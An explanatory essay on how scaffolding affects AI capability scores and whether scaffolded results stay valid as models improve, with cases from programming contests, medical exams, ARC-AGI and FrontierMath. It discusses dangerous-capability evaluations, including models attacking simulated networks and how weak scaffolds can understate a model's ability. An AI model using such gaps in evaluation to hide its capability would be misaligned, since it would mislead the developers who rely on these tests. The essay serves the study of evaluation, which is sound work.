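# Whether capability evaluations built on custom scaffolding stay valid as models improve

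## What a scaffold is and how it enters a capability score

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, checks the results and reports a score, usually the share of tasks solved. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use such scores to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Companies also use them to judge whether a system could take over particular work.

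The model in these tests is usually a large language model, a program that has been trained on a large amount of text and responds to text with more text. On its own it cannot open a file or run a command, so evaluators surround it with ordinary software, called a scaffold, that passes it the task, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a very simple example, a model with access to an external calculator for arithmetic. Other scaffolds took a team months to build for a single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). A later model with almost no scaffold may then outperform the earlier model and its elaborate scaffold, which makes it unclear how useful the earlier result still is.

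The stakes are highest in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking a computer network. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published one attempt at such a test, the *autonomy evals guide*, for models that act on their own. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a future system could cause harm and which lesser abilities would appear before the dangerous one. They design tasks that stand in for those lesser abilities and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place. The procedure assumes that the lesser abilities appear long enough before the dangerous one for the developer to act. A poor scaffold leaves less time because evaluators detect the lesser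 abilities late.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Its methods include better prompts, better scaffolds, more computation and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

### One run of a simple loop

Agents are systems that act over many steps, rather than only producing text. *SemaClaw* (2026) traces the shift from text-only models to agents back to the idea of alternating reasoning and action in one loop. Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave this loop its standard form in *ReAct* (2022). They tested it with Google's language model PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The model could issue three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" returned the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer.

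The researchers wrote six worked examples into the prompt to show the model the format. One asks whom the creator of the *Simpsons* character Milhouse named him after. The first thought is that this is the only thing to find out, and the command Search[Milhouse] follows. The search returns the opening sentences of the page, which include the character's full name and the actress who voices him, but no namesake. The next thought is that the namesake is missing and that "named after" may be worth looking up. Lookup[named after] returns a sentence about US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. After a final thought concluding that the answer is Nixon, Finish[Richard Nixon] ends the run.

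In a live run, the model only writes thoughts and commands. The scaffold recognises each command, runs the search, adds the result to the text the model has seen so far (its context), and calls the model again, until the model gives an answer or the steps run out. The scaffold's design affects the score. Yao and colleagues gave the model a search tool much weaker than the best available, to force it to reason its way to the right page. They also tried a fallback for runs that reached no answer in seven steps, which sampled several answers reasoned out without tools and took the most common one. With this fallback, the same model's score rose from 27.4% to 35.1%.

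### What a scaffold can add

Modern scaffolds do a good deal more than this loop. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied how scaffolds affect benchmark results, give a list that comes down to the following:

- Tools, such as a command line, a file editor or web search.
- Context management. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task something has to determine which earlier text stays, which gets shortened and which drops out.
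- Memory, meaning material that the scaffold stores outside the context and brings back later.
- Prompts, from a single instruction to planning templates and written guides to one type of task.
- Calls to other models, for instance to hand over part of the work.
- Repeated sampling and selection. The model makes several attempts, and a vote or some other rule picks the one to submit.
- Steps in which the model reviews its own work before going on.

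A plain scaffold is a simple general loop with common tools, used unchanged across many tasks. A bespoke scaffold is designed for a single benchmark or a single kind of task. A product scaffold is one that a company ships to users, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and is usually tuned to the company's own models. These categories can overlap, and Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the benchmark-specific scaffolds in their data are quite general in design.

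A custom scaffold can also do part of the task for the agent. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a ladder that runs from an open instruction, through a broad prompt and a list of skills, to a scripted pipeline. The bottom of the ladder tests whether the agent can discover a method, while the levels near the top test whether it can carry out and adapt a method that somebody has already found. Some of the credit for a high score near the top therefore belongs to the people who wrote the pipeline.

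### What belongs to the test and not to the scaffold

Several other things affect a score and are easy to confuse with the scaffold, partly because many authors call the scaffold a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates two uses of that word. An "evaluation harness" runs the whole test, hands out tasks and adds up grades. An "agent harness (or scaffold)" is the system that lets the model act. It also defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt.

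Faults in the task or the grader can look like faults in the model. Anthropic mentions tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the grader checked only one location, so an agent could fail whatever its scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, adds that scores can also vary with the agent's computing environment and the service the evaluator uses to reach the model. Some services cut answers short or return errors, which lowers the score if the evaluator counts them as wrong answers.

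The token budget also needs to be distinguished from the scaffold. Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write, and the budget limits how many the model may use on a task. A larger budget allows longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts, all of which are test-time computation. Scaffolds use up this budget. One of the methods that Yao and colleagues compared generated 21 lines of reasoning per question, with no tools, and took the majority answer. Someone who sees only the higher score could credit the voting scheme, when much of the gain may come from making 21 attempts instead of one.

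Anthropic describes a measure for repeated attempts called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a 98% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts. But the grader identifies the successful attempt, and outside the test there may be no grader. If the scaffold has to pick one of the three attempts to submit and picks badly, the system's success rate will be far below 98%. This hardly matters for some dangerous tasks, since an attacker who tries three ways into a network will notice which one worked.

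### Writing the score down

With the tasks and the grader fixed, a score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget:

S(model, scaffold, budget)

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, likewise define an agent as a model plus its harness and argue that performance belongs to the pair. S has no value until all three of its inputs are specified. To find out what a scaffold contributes, an evaluator changes the scaffold and keeps the other two fixed. *Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes a related quantity, the least complex scaffold with which a given model reaches a given success rate on given tasks. It does not measure this quantity and calls the underlying idea a hypothesis. Still, the quantity gives one exact meaning to the claim that better models need less scaffolding, namely that this minimum falls from one model to the next.

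The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation of the same model would give:

gap = (highest S within reach) − S(model, scaffold, budget)

"Within reach" has to cover other scaffolds, larger budgets and lightly fine-tuned versions of the model, and it has no natural limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the limit at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of elicitation is an open question. The size of the gap therefore depends on which actors the evaluator is worried about.

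Nobody can try every scaffold, so evaluators have to estimate the gap. In its guidelines, METR (2024) suggests doing this by looking at why the model fails. The evaluator improves the scaffold on one set of tasks, then scores the model on another. Some failures on the second set are "spurious", meaning that a little more work would remove them. For example, the scaffold may have accidentally cut off the instructions, or the agent may have submitted its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. The evaluator fixes these problems and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, still count as failures. The evaluator may also add a safety margin for capability that later elicitation could reveal, and has to declare that margin sufficient. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called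 its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a good scaffold may reveal an ability the model already had or may create a new one, and that nobody has a clear way to tell which. Someone who credits the model with an ability that the scaffold supplied will overestimate the model. This is a serious problem for a theory of what models know, but it is less serious for a dangerous-capability evaluation, at least where an attacker could also build the scaffold, because the harm comes from the model and the scaffold together.

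### Three meanings of "still valid"

When people ask whether an old scaffolded result is still valid, they may be asking whether it remains true of the system the evaluators tested. If a particular model with a particular scaffold solved half the tasks in 2024, later progress cannot change that. A broken grader, answers that leaked into the training data, or missing information about the setup can undermine the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the evaluator elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration. When the evaluator reports the configuration, the claim is limited to that setup and stays valid as models improve.

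They may instead be asking whether the old score can be compared with a newer model's. That comparison needs the same tasks, the same grader, similar budgets and a rule about scaffolds that suits its purpose. Epoch AI recommends a standardised scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what frontier models can do. Gundlach and colleagues would hold the scaffold fixed at the one people will actually use when predicting ordinary performance, and take the best of several when finding a model's maximum. Comparing one model's score on a custom scaffold with another's on a plain one follows neither source's advice. There is little official guidance so far. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network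 for AI measurement, leaves scaffold design to other documents.

For safety, the most important meaning is whether the old result still puts an upper limit on what a model can be made to do now. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, at least in that setup, but a failure shows only that the model did not manage it with that scaffold and budget. To conclude that the model cannot do it, the evaluator needs an argument that the elicitation gap is small. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which lays out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, asks for a documented elicitation process and an independent review of it, including the transcripts of individual runs. Even a good argument can later stop holding. The DeepMind paper warns that a developer could release a model widely and then learn, from a newly discovered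 technique, that its safeguards were too weak. This can happen without any change to the model, and even though the old score is still an accurate record of the old test.

### An invented example

In a made-up example where every run has the same budget, an old model solves 20% of a benchmark's tasks with a plain scaffold and 50% with a bespoke one. A new model solves 60% with the plain scaffold. Nobody has run the new model with the bespoke scaffold, where its score could be 45%, 60% or 85%.

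| New model with bespoke scaffold | Scaffold's gain, old model | Scaffold's gain, new model | New model's lead, both with bespoke scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | +30 points | −15 points | −5 points |
| 60% | +30 points | 0 points | +10 points |
| 85% | +30 points | +25 points | +35 points |

In every row the new plain system beats the old scaffolded one by 10 points, 60% against 50%. It is tempting to conclude that scaffolding has stopped mattering, but the comparison cannot support that. Leaving out the budget, which is constant:

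S(new, plain) − S(old, bespoke) = [S(new, plain) − S(old, plain)] − [S(old, bespoke) − S(old, plain)]

Substituting the numbers gives 10 = 40 − 30. Changing the model added 40 points on the plain scaffold, and the bespoke scaffold added 30 points to the old model's score. The sum omits the new model's score with the bespoke scaffold, which is needed to measure that scaffold's effect on the new model.

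Each possible score has a plausible explanation. At 45%, the bespoke scaffold might be forcing the new model through steps that compensated for weaknesses only the old model had. An evaluator who used only that scaffold would rank the new model below the old one. At 60%, the scaffold neither helps nor hurts the new model. At 85%, it still helps a great deal, and a safety team that ran only the plain test would badly underestimate the model. Suppose the developer had decided in advance that any score above 70% calls for stronger safeguards. Because the plain test gives 60%, the developer releases the model without them, but anyone who still has the old scaffold can reach 85%.

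Even with all four scores, whether the scaffold's gain has shrunk depends on how one measures it. In the 85% case, the gain falls from 30 points to 25, but the new model had only 40 points left to gain. As a share of the tasks each model failed with the plain scaffold, the gain rises from 37.5% to 62.5%. Gundlach and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of success, because a point near the top of the scale can represent a larger gain in ability than a point in the middle. By that measure the gain changes little, since the scaffold multiplies the old model's odds by 4 and the new model's by about 3.8.

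The comparison also depends on the two scaffolds having equal budgets. If the bespoke scaffold had made ten attempts at each task and the plain one had made only one, some of the old model's 30 points might have come from the extra attempts. The evaluator could check this by running the plain scaffold ten times per task and choosing the answer by a simple vote.

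## Three views on what a scaffolded result is worth

The made-up example left out the new model's score with the old bespoke scaffold, and researchers disagree about what that number tends to be. Those who hold the absorption view expect it to be close to the new model's plain score, because training has taught the model to do for itself what the scaffold used to do. On the headroom view, it is usually considerably higher, because a good scaffold adds something to strong models as well as weak ones. On the more cautious pairing view, a score describes a model together with a scaffold, so nobody should guess the missing number from the others. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some hold parts of two.

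### Absorption: training takes over the scaffold's work

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes the fullest case for absorption. It compares o1-ioi, which relied on a pipeline hand-built for one programming contest, with o3, a later general-purpose model that did without it. The researchers say that o1-ioi's success "hinged on human intervention", since people had to define and implement its strategies. They concluded that the strategies o3 developed on its own during training were "a more than adequate replacement" for the hand-built pipeline.

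Reinforcement learning can teach a model strategies that a scaffold once supplied. The developer has the model attempt many problems and adjusts it so that whatever it did in successful attempts becomes more likely. Suppose the designers of a scaffold have found that checking a program against a slower, simpler one catches mistakes. A model that happens to try this during training will get more answers right, so training will strengthen the habit even though nobody asked for it. OpenAI researchers found that when an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a simple brute-force solution and compared its outputs with those of its faster program. They describe this as only partly reproducing the old strategy. In the contest test, they still drew many solutions per problem and used a simple rule to choose which ones to submit.

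Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about medical exam questions in *From Medprompt to o1*, revisiting their own method. Medprompt was a pipeline for GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. It showed the model similar questions with their solutions, had it reason step by step, and took a vote over several answers. After trying o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with built-in reasoning, they wrote that advances in training "have begun to internalize the principles behind prompt engineering". The instruction to reason step by step became unnecessary because o1-preview already reasons before it answers. Solved examples tended to make its answers worse, but voting still helped on every benchmark.

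This split makes sense because a model can learn a habit of reasoning in training, but a vote needs extra runs, which cost money. Nori and colleagues point out that search and databases give a model information beyond its fixed training data, and they expect tools and teams of cooperating models to remain useful. Their paper therefore supports absorption for prompts that tell a model how to think, but offers much less support for absorption of the other things a scaffold can add.

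The same pattern has turned up in a test of dangerous capabilities. *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026), from Anthropic's red team, reports that earlier Claude models needed a custom toolkit to complete attacks on simulated computer networks, while a newer one completed some of them with standard tools. The team calls this trajectory "consistent with other trends we have observed in AI progress" and expects it to continue. It also warns against overstating the result, since the newer model did not succeed every time and, without the toolkit, made no progress on most of the networks.

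If models usually learn in training to do what scaffolds did for earlier models, a result from a custom scaffold is an early look at what later models will do without one. This is an inference from the order of events, since none of the three sources states it as a forecasting rule or estimates how long the wait will be. Anyone who accepts it has a good reason to test every model with the same plain scaffold, because that score measures the part of performance that lasts, while months of work on a custom scaffold give only a short preview. Epoch AI adds that people who customise the scaffold for each model risk tuning it to the test, which is a separate reason to use a common one.

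### Headroom: scaffolds keep adding capability

Gundlach and colleagues, who found large scaffold effects on several benchmarks, expect that scaffolds' importance "will continue — or grow". They think it is less likely that more powerful models will design the tools they need as they need them. They label this expectation as a personal view and acknowledge that their data cover too little time to show whether scaffolds have been improving.

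Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons. Scaffold engineering is a young field, so more effort and competition may produce much better designs, and AI systems may take over part of the search for them. They also expect scaffolds to combine several models in complicated ways on long tasks, which would make good scaffolds expensive and hard to copy. A developer can also train a model inside its own scaffold while adapting the scaffold to the model's strengths. Anthropic could do this with Claude and Claude Code, although Gundlach and colleagues cannot show that it already benefits from this.

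That last reason relies on the same mechanism as the absorption view but leads to a different result. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever succeeds in the training setting. A model trained with few aids may learn to do without them, while one trained inside an elaborate scaffold may learn to use it better, so the benefit of the scaffold could grow. The OpenAI paper and the argument about Claude Code may therefore both be right about the models they describe.

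Gundlach and colleagues also see a security problem. If a scaffold works well with many models, anyone who steals it can make all of them more capable with little adaptation. A thief who steals a scaffold that works well only with the model it was built for also needs that model to get the full benefit. They note that the scaffolding behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March. A developer cannot learn from a plain test how much such a leak would matter, because the test doesn't measure what the better scaffold adds.

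More recent support comes from *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which tested agents built on OpenAI's Codex in puzzle games and command-line tasks. The paper accepts that stronger models may eventually work out useful procedures for themselves, but finds that developer-supplied scaffolding still gave an advantage with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. The more prescriptive agent followed procedures that the general agent already had the information and tools to construct. Part of its advantage came from a convention written in the description of the environment. So a model that could in principle do without a scaffold may still fail to do so in a test. The paper does not settle whether scaffolding helps by improving the use of information and tools, by adding computation, or both.

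### The dispute over commercial coding tools

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the company Conjecture, made a stronger version of the headroom argument in a forum post. He claimed that AI is probably in an "overhang", meaning that existing models have a lot of capability that nobody has yet tapped. When GPT-3 came out, people knew few of the things it could do, and they discovered the rest by experimenting, writing better prompts and building better scaffolds. He expects the same of current models, because companies now put much more work into the next generation of models than into studying the last one. If he is right, a policy that requires a developer to stop once a model reaches some level of capability could take effect much too late.

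In the comments, Alfour applied this to evaluators. He argued that coding products such as Cursor and Claude Code do much better at coding than models fine-tuned for it, mainly because of their scaffolding. METR does not build such products, and he did not see why its work should settle how useful they are. He also thought evaluators face a dilemma, because weak scaffolds miss capabilities and create false confidence, while building strong ones publicly helps make AI more capable. He said that trusting a reassuring result requires believing that the evaluators are better at elicitation than researchers will be in the next two, five or ten years.

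Other participants disputed the premise. One pointed out that a recent Claude model with only a command line was not far behind on a standard coding benchmark. Companies advertise benchmark scores when they release a model, but the makers of Claude Code and Cursor do not advertise them for those products, which would be odd if the scaffold added much. The same participant argued that METR had worked hard to raise scores on its own tasks and had beaten many commercial scaffolds of the time, but had gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to improve their training.

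Another participant asked for one useful task that current models could do with better elicitation. Alfour argued that a lack of examples would not count against him, because people will know much more about using today's models in three years. This is a fair warning, but it makes the claim very hard to test, since he could attribute any failed search for hidden capability to methods not yet invented. A third participant suggested the better question of whether the best models from six, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models with the best possible elicitation. Evaluators can investigate that now, at least for older models that are still available.

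The replies are strongest for coding benchmarks. Developers train their models heavily on such tasks, and one participant argued that large-scale reinforcement learning should bring out most of the easily accessible ability there, at least for the budget used in training. For messier work, this participant proposed assuming, as a rough upper bound, that better elicitation could raise the model to the level it already reaches on the tasks it trained on. Yet the same person found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort could make models much more helpful to someone developing biological weapons. That is a large concession, because dangerous-capability evaluations exist to measure such help. Someone else replied that a rough bound may be useful but is not good enough for high-quality assurance, since current elicitation methods might gradually stop working on more advanced systems.

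METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) later addressed the doubt about coding products and found no clear advantage for them on its tasks. METR suggests this may be because people mostly use the products interactively, while its tests run without human input. It also notes that its tasks probably differ from real-world work, so the finding does not establish how much a skilled person can do with Claude Code.

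### Pairing: a score belongs to the model and scaffold together

People who hold the pairing view think it is incomplete to ask how much capability "the model" has, as the forum participants did. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) calls scores from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". Starace, an independent researcher, ran several models with the same three scaffolds on a benchmark for general assistants and found that a scaffold's effect varied with the model and the difficulty of the tasks. He considers a comparison close to uninterpretable when two teams test different models with different scaffolds. He also warns against assuming that a scaffold that helps one family of models will help another.

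Starace advises evaluators to run at least one alternative scaffold and check whether the score changes. A large change shows readers that the reported score depends heavily on the scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) supports this advice with a comparison of five scaffolds that all used the same older model, GPT-4o, to fix software faults. Each scaffold solved some problems that others missed, so even the best one made the model look less capable than it was. Some of the gap between the best scaffold and all five combined may come from making five attempts instead of one.

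The Epoch AI post, which gives its authors' views and not the organisation's, takes a similar position on agent benchmarks. It says that the scaffold matters more than any other choice in setting up such a test. It also says that testing with a standardised scaffold answers a different question from testing with a leading product, and that either choice involves trade-offs in reproducibility and engineering work. But it adds that scaffolds have a particularly large effect on weaker models, which fits the absorption view better than the headroom view.

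The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, came to the pairing view after starting with a common scaffold. It had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold could serve many models. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a result that made the team doubt this assumption. The team is now considering model-specific scaffolds, and it wants companies to disclose which scaffold they used when they publish a score.

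On the pairing view, "what can the model do?" has no answer until someone names a use or a set of scaffolds. This rule is sound for measurement but helps little with prediction. For example, an evaluator who has tested three scaffolds can't use it to estimate how much a fourth would raise the best score.

### Where the views part

People who hold the absorption view expect later models with plain scaffolds to routinely overtake earlier bespoke systems. If the bespoke systems stayed ahead for several model generations, that would be strong evidence against the absorption view. If later models with plain scaffolds did overtake them, that would be weaker evidence against the headroom view because, as in the made-up example, the new model might do better still with a good scaffold.

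The headroom and absorption views disagree more sharply about whether the gain from scaffolding shrinks as models improve. To test this, evaluators would have to run successive models with both a plain scaffold and a good bespoke one, on equal budgets and on tasks that leave even the best model room to improve. The bespoke scaffold would also have to suit the newer models, since an outdated one would make scaffolding in general look useless. A gain that fell towards zero would count against the headroom view, and one that held steady or grew would count against the absorption view. The pairing view is compatible with either result, but it would lose most of its practical importance if the gain were small across many models, scaffolds and tasks, because a score would then be very nearly a property of the model alone.

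There is also disagreement about whether a common scaffold can hold a new model back. The leaderboard team offers two possible explanations for its surprising result: detailed instructions that helped less capable models may hinder more capable ones, or newer Claude models may be tuned to work well with Claude Code. If the instructions are to blame, the absorption view still holds, and evaluators should switch to a plainer scaffold. If tuning is to blame, even a plain scaffold will understate some models' capabilities, which greatly weakens the case for treating it as neutral. An evaluator could help distinguish the two explanations by also running the new model in a plain loop. If it did as well there as in Claude Code on the same budget, the old instructions would be the likelier cause.

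For a safety decision, the absorption view implies that success with a custom scaffold is an early warning that ordinary users will soon have the same capability. The warning would have failed if evaluators had tried good custom scaffolds on earlier models and found nothing, and a dangerous ability then first appeared in a plain model. On the headroom view, a failed plain test is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve, so the developer needs a safety margin. It would count against this view if several independent teams, with plenty of time and money and permission to fine-tune the model, could not raise its score much above the plain result. On the pairing view, a result supports conclusions only about the scaffolds evaluators tested and the uses they named, which is awkward for a developer because attackers choose their own scaffolds. That limit would be too strict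 if scores from a few varied scaffolds reliably predicted how the model performs with untested ones.

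## Hand-built pipelines and the general models that followed them

Most of the support for the absorption view comes from cases where a general-purpose model overtook a system hand-built for one test. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored o1-ioi, which the company had built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. But the lack of a hand-built pipeline was not the only difference between o3 and o1-ioi, and similar pipelines have since substantially raised other models' scores.

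### How o1-ioi chose its entries

At IOI 2024, contestants had ten hours for six problems worth 600 points in total. Each problem consists of subtasks with different limits on the input, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some of the points. A contestant may submit at most 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask. A model can write thousands of programs in ten hours, so its score depends heavily on which 50 are submitted for each problem.

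OpenAI took o1, a model that it had trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on hard programming problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* sets out what happened next:

1. The team made a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, leaving out the information about the others.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. (A later passage in the paper gives 10,000 per problem.)
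3. The model also wrote programs that produce random test inputs, and further programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 of them per subtask.
4. The system ran the candidate programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster. Two programs that agree on every input probably do the same thing, so entering both is usually a waste.
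5. A learned scoring function rated each program, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the contest's public examples. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every entry already taken from it. The team tuned the weights by simulating the contest on problems from earlier years.
6. The system went round the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and entered the best program from the best cluster. Once it had solved a subtask, it stopped working on it. If a larger subtask included the solved one, it also threw out candidates for the larger subtask that disagreed with the solution.

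This is a bespoke scaffold in the strictest sense, since several of the steps make sense only under IOI scoring.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random picks from its programs would have scored 156 on average, so the selection steps added 57 points. OpenAI also tried the same model with a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy. It scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model was therefore already generating programs good enough for gold, but the pipeline closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between random selection and that score.

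The score of 213 was an accurate contest result, but even in 2024 it was a poor estimate of what the model could produce for someone with unlimited attempts and a reliable way to recognise success.

### What else changed with o3

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, again with 50 submissions per problem, but without splitting the problems into subtasks or clustering the programs. The model scored 395.64. Leaked answers probably don't explain the score, because the contest took place after the model's training data ended and a search of that data did not find the problems.

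o3 had more reinforcement learning behind it than o1-ioi, though OpenAI doesn't give amounts. It drew far fewer samples, 1,024 per problem, but the paper does not give token counts for either system, so it is hard to say which one used more computation. The simple rule for choosing its 50 entries was to take the programs on which the model had spent the most test-time computation.

| IOI 2024, 50 entries per problem | Random selection | Most computation spent | Full o1-ioi pipeline |
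|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 156 | not reported | 213 |
| o3 | not reported | 395.64 | not reported |

The bottom right cell is empty, as it was in the made-up four-cell example, because OpenAI's researchers report no run of o3 with the old pipeline. They conclude that o3's own strategies eliminated the need for it, which is fair if the goal was a gold medal. But o3 was still about 204 points short of full marks, so there was plenty of room for the pipeline to raise its score, and we can't tell from the published scores whether it would have.

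OpenAI also tested its models on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates the competitors. o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training for o1-ioi brought the rating to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2092, and the complete pipeline raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724.

The simple filter on public examples contributed 285 of the 407 points that the pipeline added. o3 does this check itself by running its code on the examples and revising it before answering, which is good evidence that it learned the pipeline's most valuable single step in training.

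It is weaker evidence about the rest, because o3's CodeForces rating also depended on selection from outside the model. According to an appendix to the paper, a learned scoring function ranked o3's 1,162 samples per problem, and the system could then submit up to ten. The per-problem results suggest that this ranking helped considerably. On 17 problems, o3 wrote at least one correct program, but ten random picks would have had less than an even chance of including one. Those chances add up to about two problems solved, whereas the ranked picks solved 11. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the first submission was one of them.

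As OpenAI's researchers say, o3 did not use the human-designed strategies, but it still selected from multiple answers using a learned scoring function, which was also part of o1-ioi's pipeline. The 510-point gap is therefore between a better model with a simpler selection method and an older model with a more complicated one.

### Medprompt and o1-preview

Nori and colleagues come closer to supplying the missing result, because they tried parts of their old method, Medprompt, on the new model, using medical exam questions. They compared Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, with OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, so their results are now dated.

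| Benchmark | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, plain question |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam questions) | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 95.8% | 93.6% |

The Japanese exam is the benchmark least likely to be affected by leaked answers, because its questions became public after o1-preview's training data ended. On most of these benchmarks, o1-preview overtook the hand-built pipeline, but it did not on Clinical Knowledge.

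On MedQA, o1-preview was more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt and cheaper to run, so higher spending does not explain its advantage. Medprompt was still useful on smaller budgets. GPT-4o, a newer model without built-in reasoning, reached about 92% with Medprompt for roughly $50, while o1-preview with a vote over five answers reached about 96% for roughly $500.

As the previous section described, worked examples tended to hurt o1-preview, but voting helped it. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Nori and colleagues also found that asking the model to take its time made it reason for longer and answer more accurately. The fourth cell has no single value here because some parts of the pipeline had become harmful while others still helped.

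They also warn that 96% may be close to the highest possible score on MedQA, because some of its questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. If so, even an excellent scaffold could raise o1-preview's score very little, and a small gain would reflect the limits of the benchmark more than the value of scaffolding.

Voting, the one part of Medprompt that clearly survived, works when the most common answer is usually right, but on hard problems that answer is often wrong. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) built a system to address this problem. He also found that prompts prescribing how to reason lowered the performance of models from late 2025, which is consistent with what happened with o1-preview.

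### A puzzle solver built from three models

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

Land, an independent researcher, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. Some prompts presented the grids as text, others presented them as a slightly distorted picture, and others asked for a program that carries out the rule. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning side by side, and each picked the two answers it rated most likely to be correct. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer and eight gave a different wrong answer, but the judges picked the only correct candidate.

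ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verified the system on puzzles that are not public. It solved 72.9% at $38.99 per task, the highest score on the leaderboard when the results came out in February 2026. GPT-5.2 by itself, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52.9% for $1.90. The scaffold therefore added 20 points to its main component and multiplied the cost by about 20. (Faults in OpenAI's service probably inflated that cost. On the public puzzles, the system solved 76.1% for $19.69.)

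Land's abstract also compares the system with "Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%", as though the model had run alone. His results table shows that the entry came from another developer, Poetiq, which had put Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement system. It is easy to mistake a score achieved with scaffolding for the model's own.

The judging seems to account for only a small part of the gain. The full system solved 128 of 167 public test grids, and a majority vote over the same candidates would have solved 120, based on Land's figures. Most of the improvement over a single model probably came from having many varied candidates. Land did not run GPT-5.2 alone 29 times and take a vote, so it is unclear whether the variety mattered or just the number. A full run cost about $2,400, which made that sort of test expensive for one person.

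According to Land, models released after his December 2025 deadline had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. He expects the same design to score higher with stronger models, but its lead over the best of them to shrink. This is a reasonable mix of the headroom and absorption views.

Later models did pass Land's system on the easier ARC-AGI-1, where it had solved 94.5% for $11.40 per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 98% for $0.52 per task, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and the ARC Prize Foundation gives 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a July 2026 post. ARC Prize verified all three scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also about 22 times cheaper than Land's system. Running his design on these models now would reveal little on this benchmark, since it could add two or three points at most.

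### Google's AI co-mathematician

FrontierMath is a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI. A mathematician who wrote problems for it recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the organisers expected models to solve less than 5% of the first three tiers for years. Within months, models were solving 10% to 25%, so Epoch AI brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to write a much harder fourth tier.

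A year later, Google DeepMind used that tier to test a system for assisting professional mathematicians, described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). One agent coordinates the project and divides it among others, which can search the literature, write and test code, or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check each report and can send it back. For the benchmark, the researchers switched off the conversation with the user and told the system to return one final answer within 48 hours.

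Epoch AI ran the test itself, so the developers never saw the problems. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%). Its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19% with Epoch AI's standard scaffold.

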